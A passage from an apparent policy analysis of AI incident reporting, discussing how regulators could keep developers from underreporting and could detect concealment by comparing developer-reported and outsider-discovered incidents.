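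The most serious objection is that developers will report less if their reports count against them. The European Commission's chapter partly addresses this by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. A regulator could go further and count a self-reported incident as a finding only if the developer broke a rule, reported late or failed to correct the cause. It could also set much higher penalties for hiding an incident than for having one.

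The regulator can check for underreporting by tracking who discovers incidents. Suppose it learns of 20 incidents in one year, 15 from developers and five from outsiders. The next year it learns of 12, six from each. The total has fallen by 40%, but the outsiders' share has doubled from 25% to 50%, which suggests that developers are reporting less. Developers may be hiding incidents, but their own monitoring also misses some. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. To tell concealment from poor monitoring, the regulator would have to compare a developer's internal logs with the date the developer says it discovered each incident.
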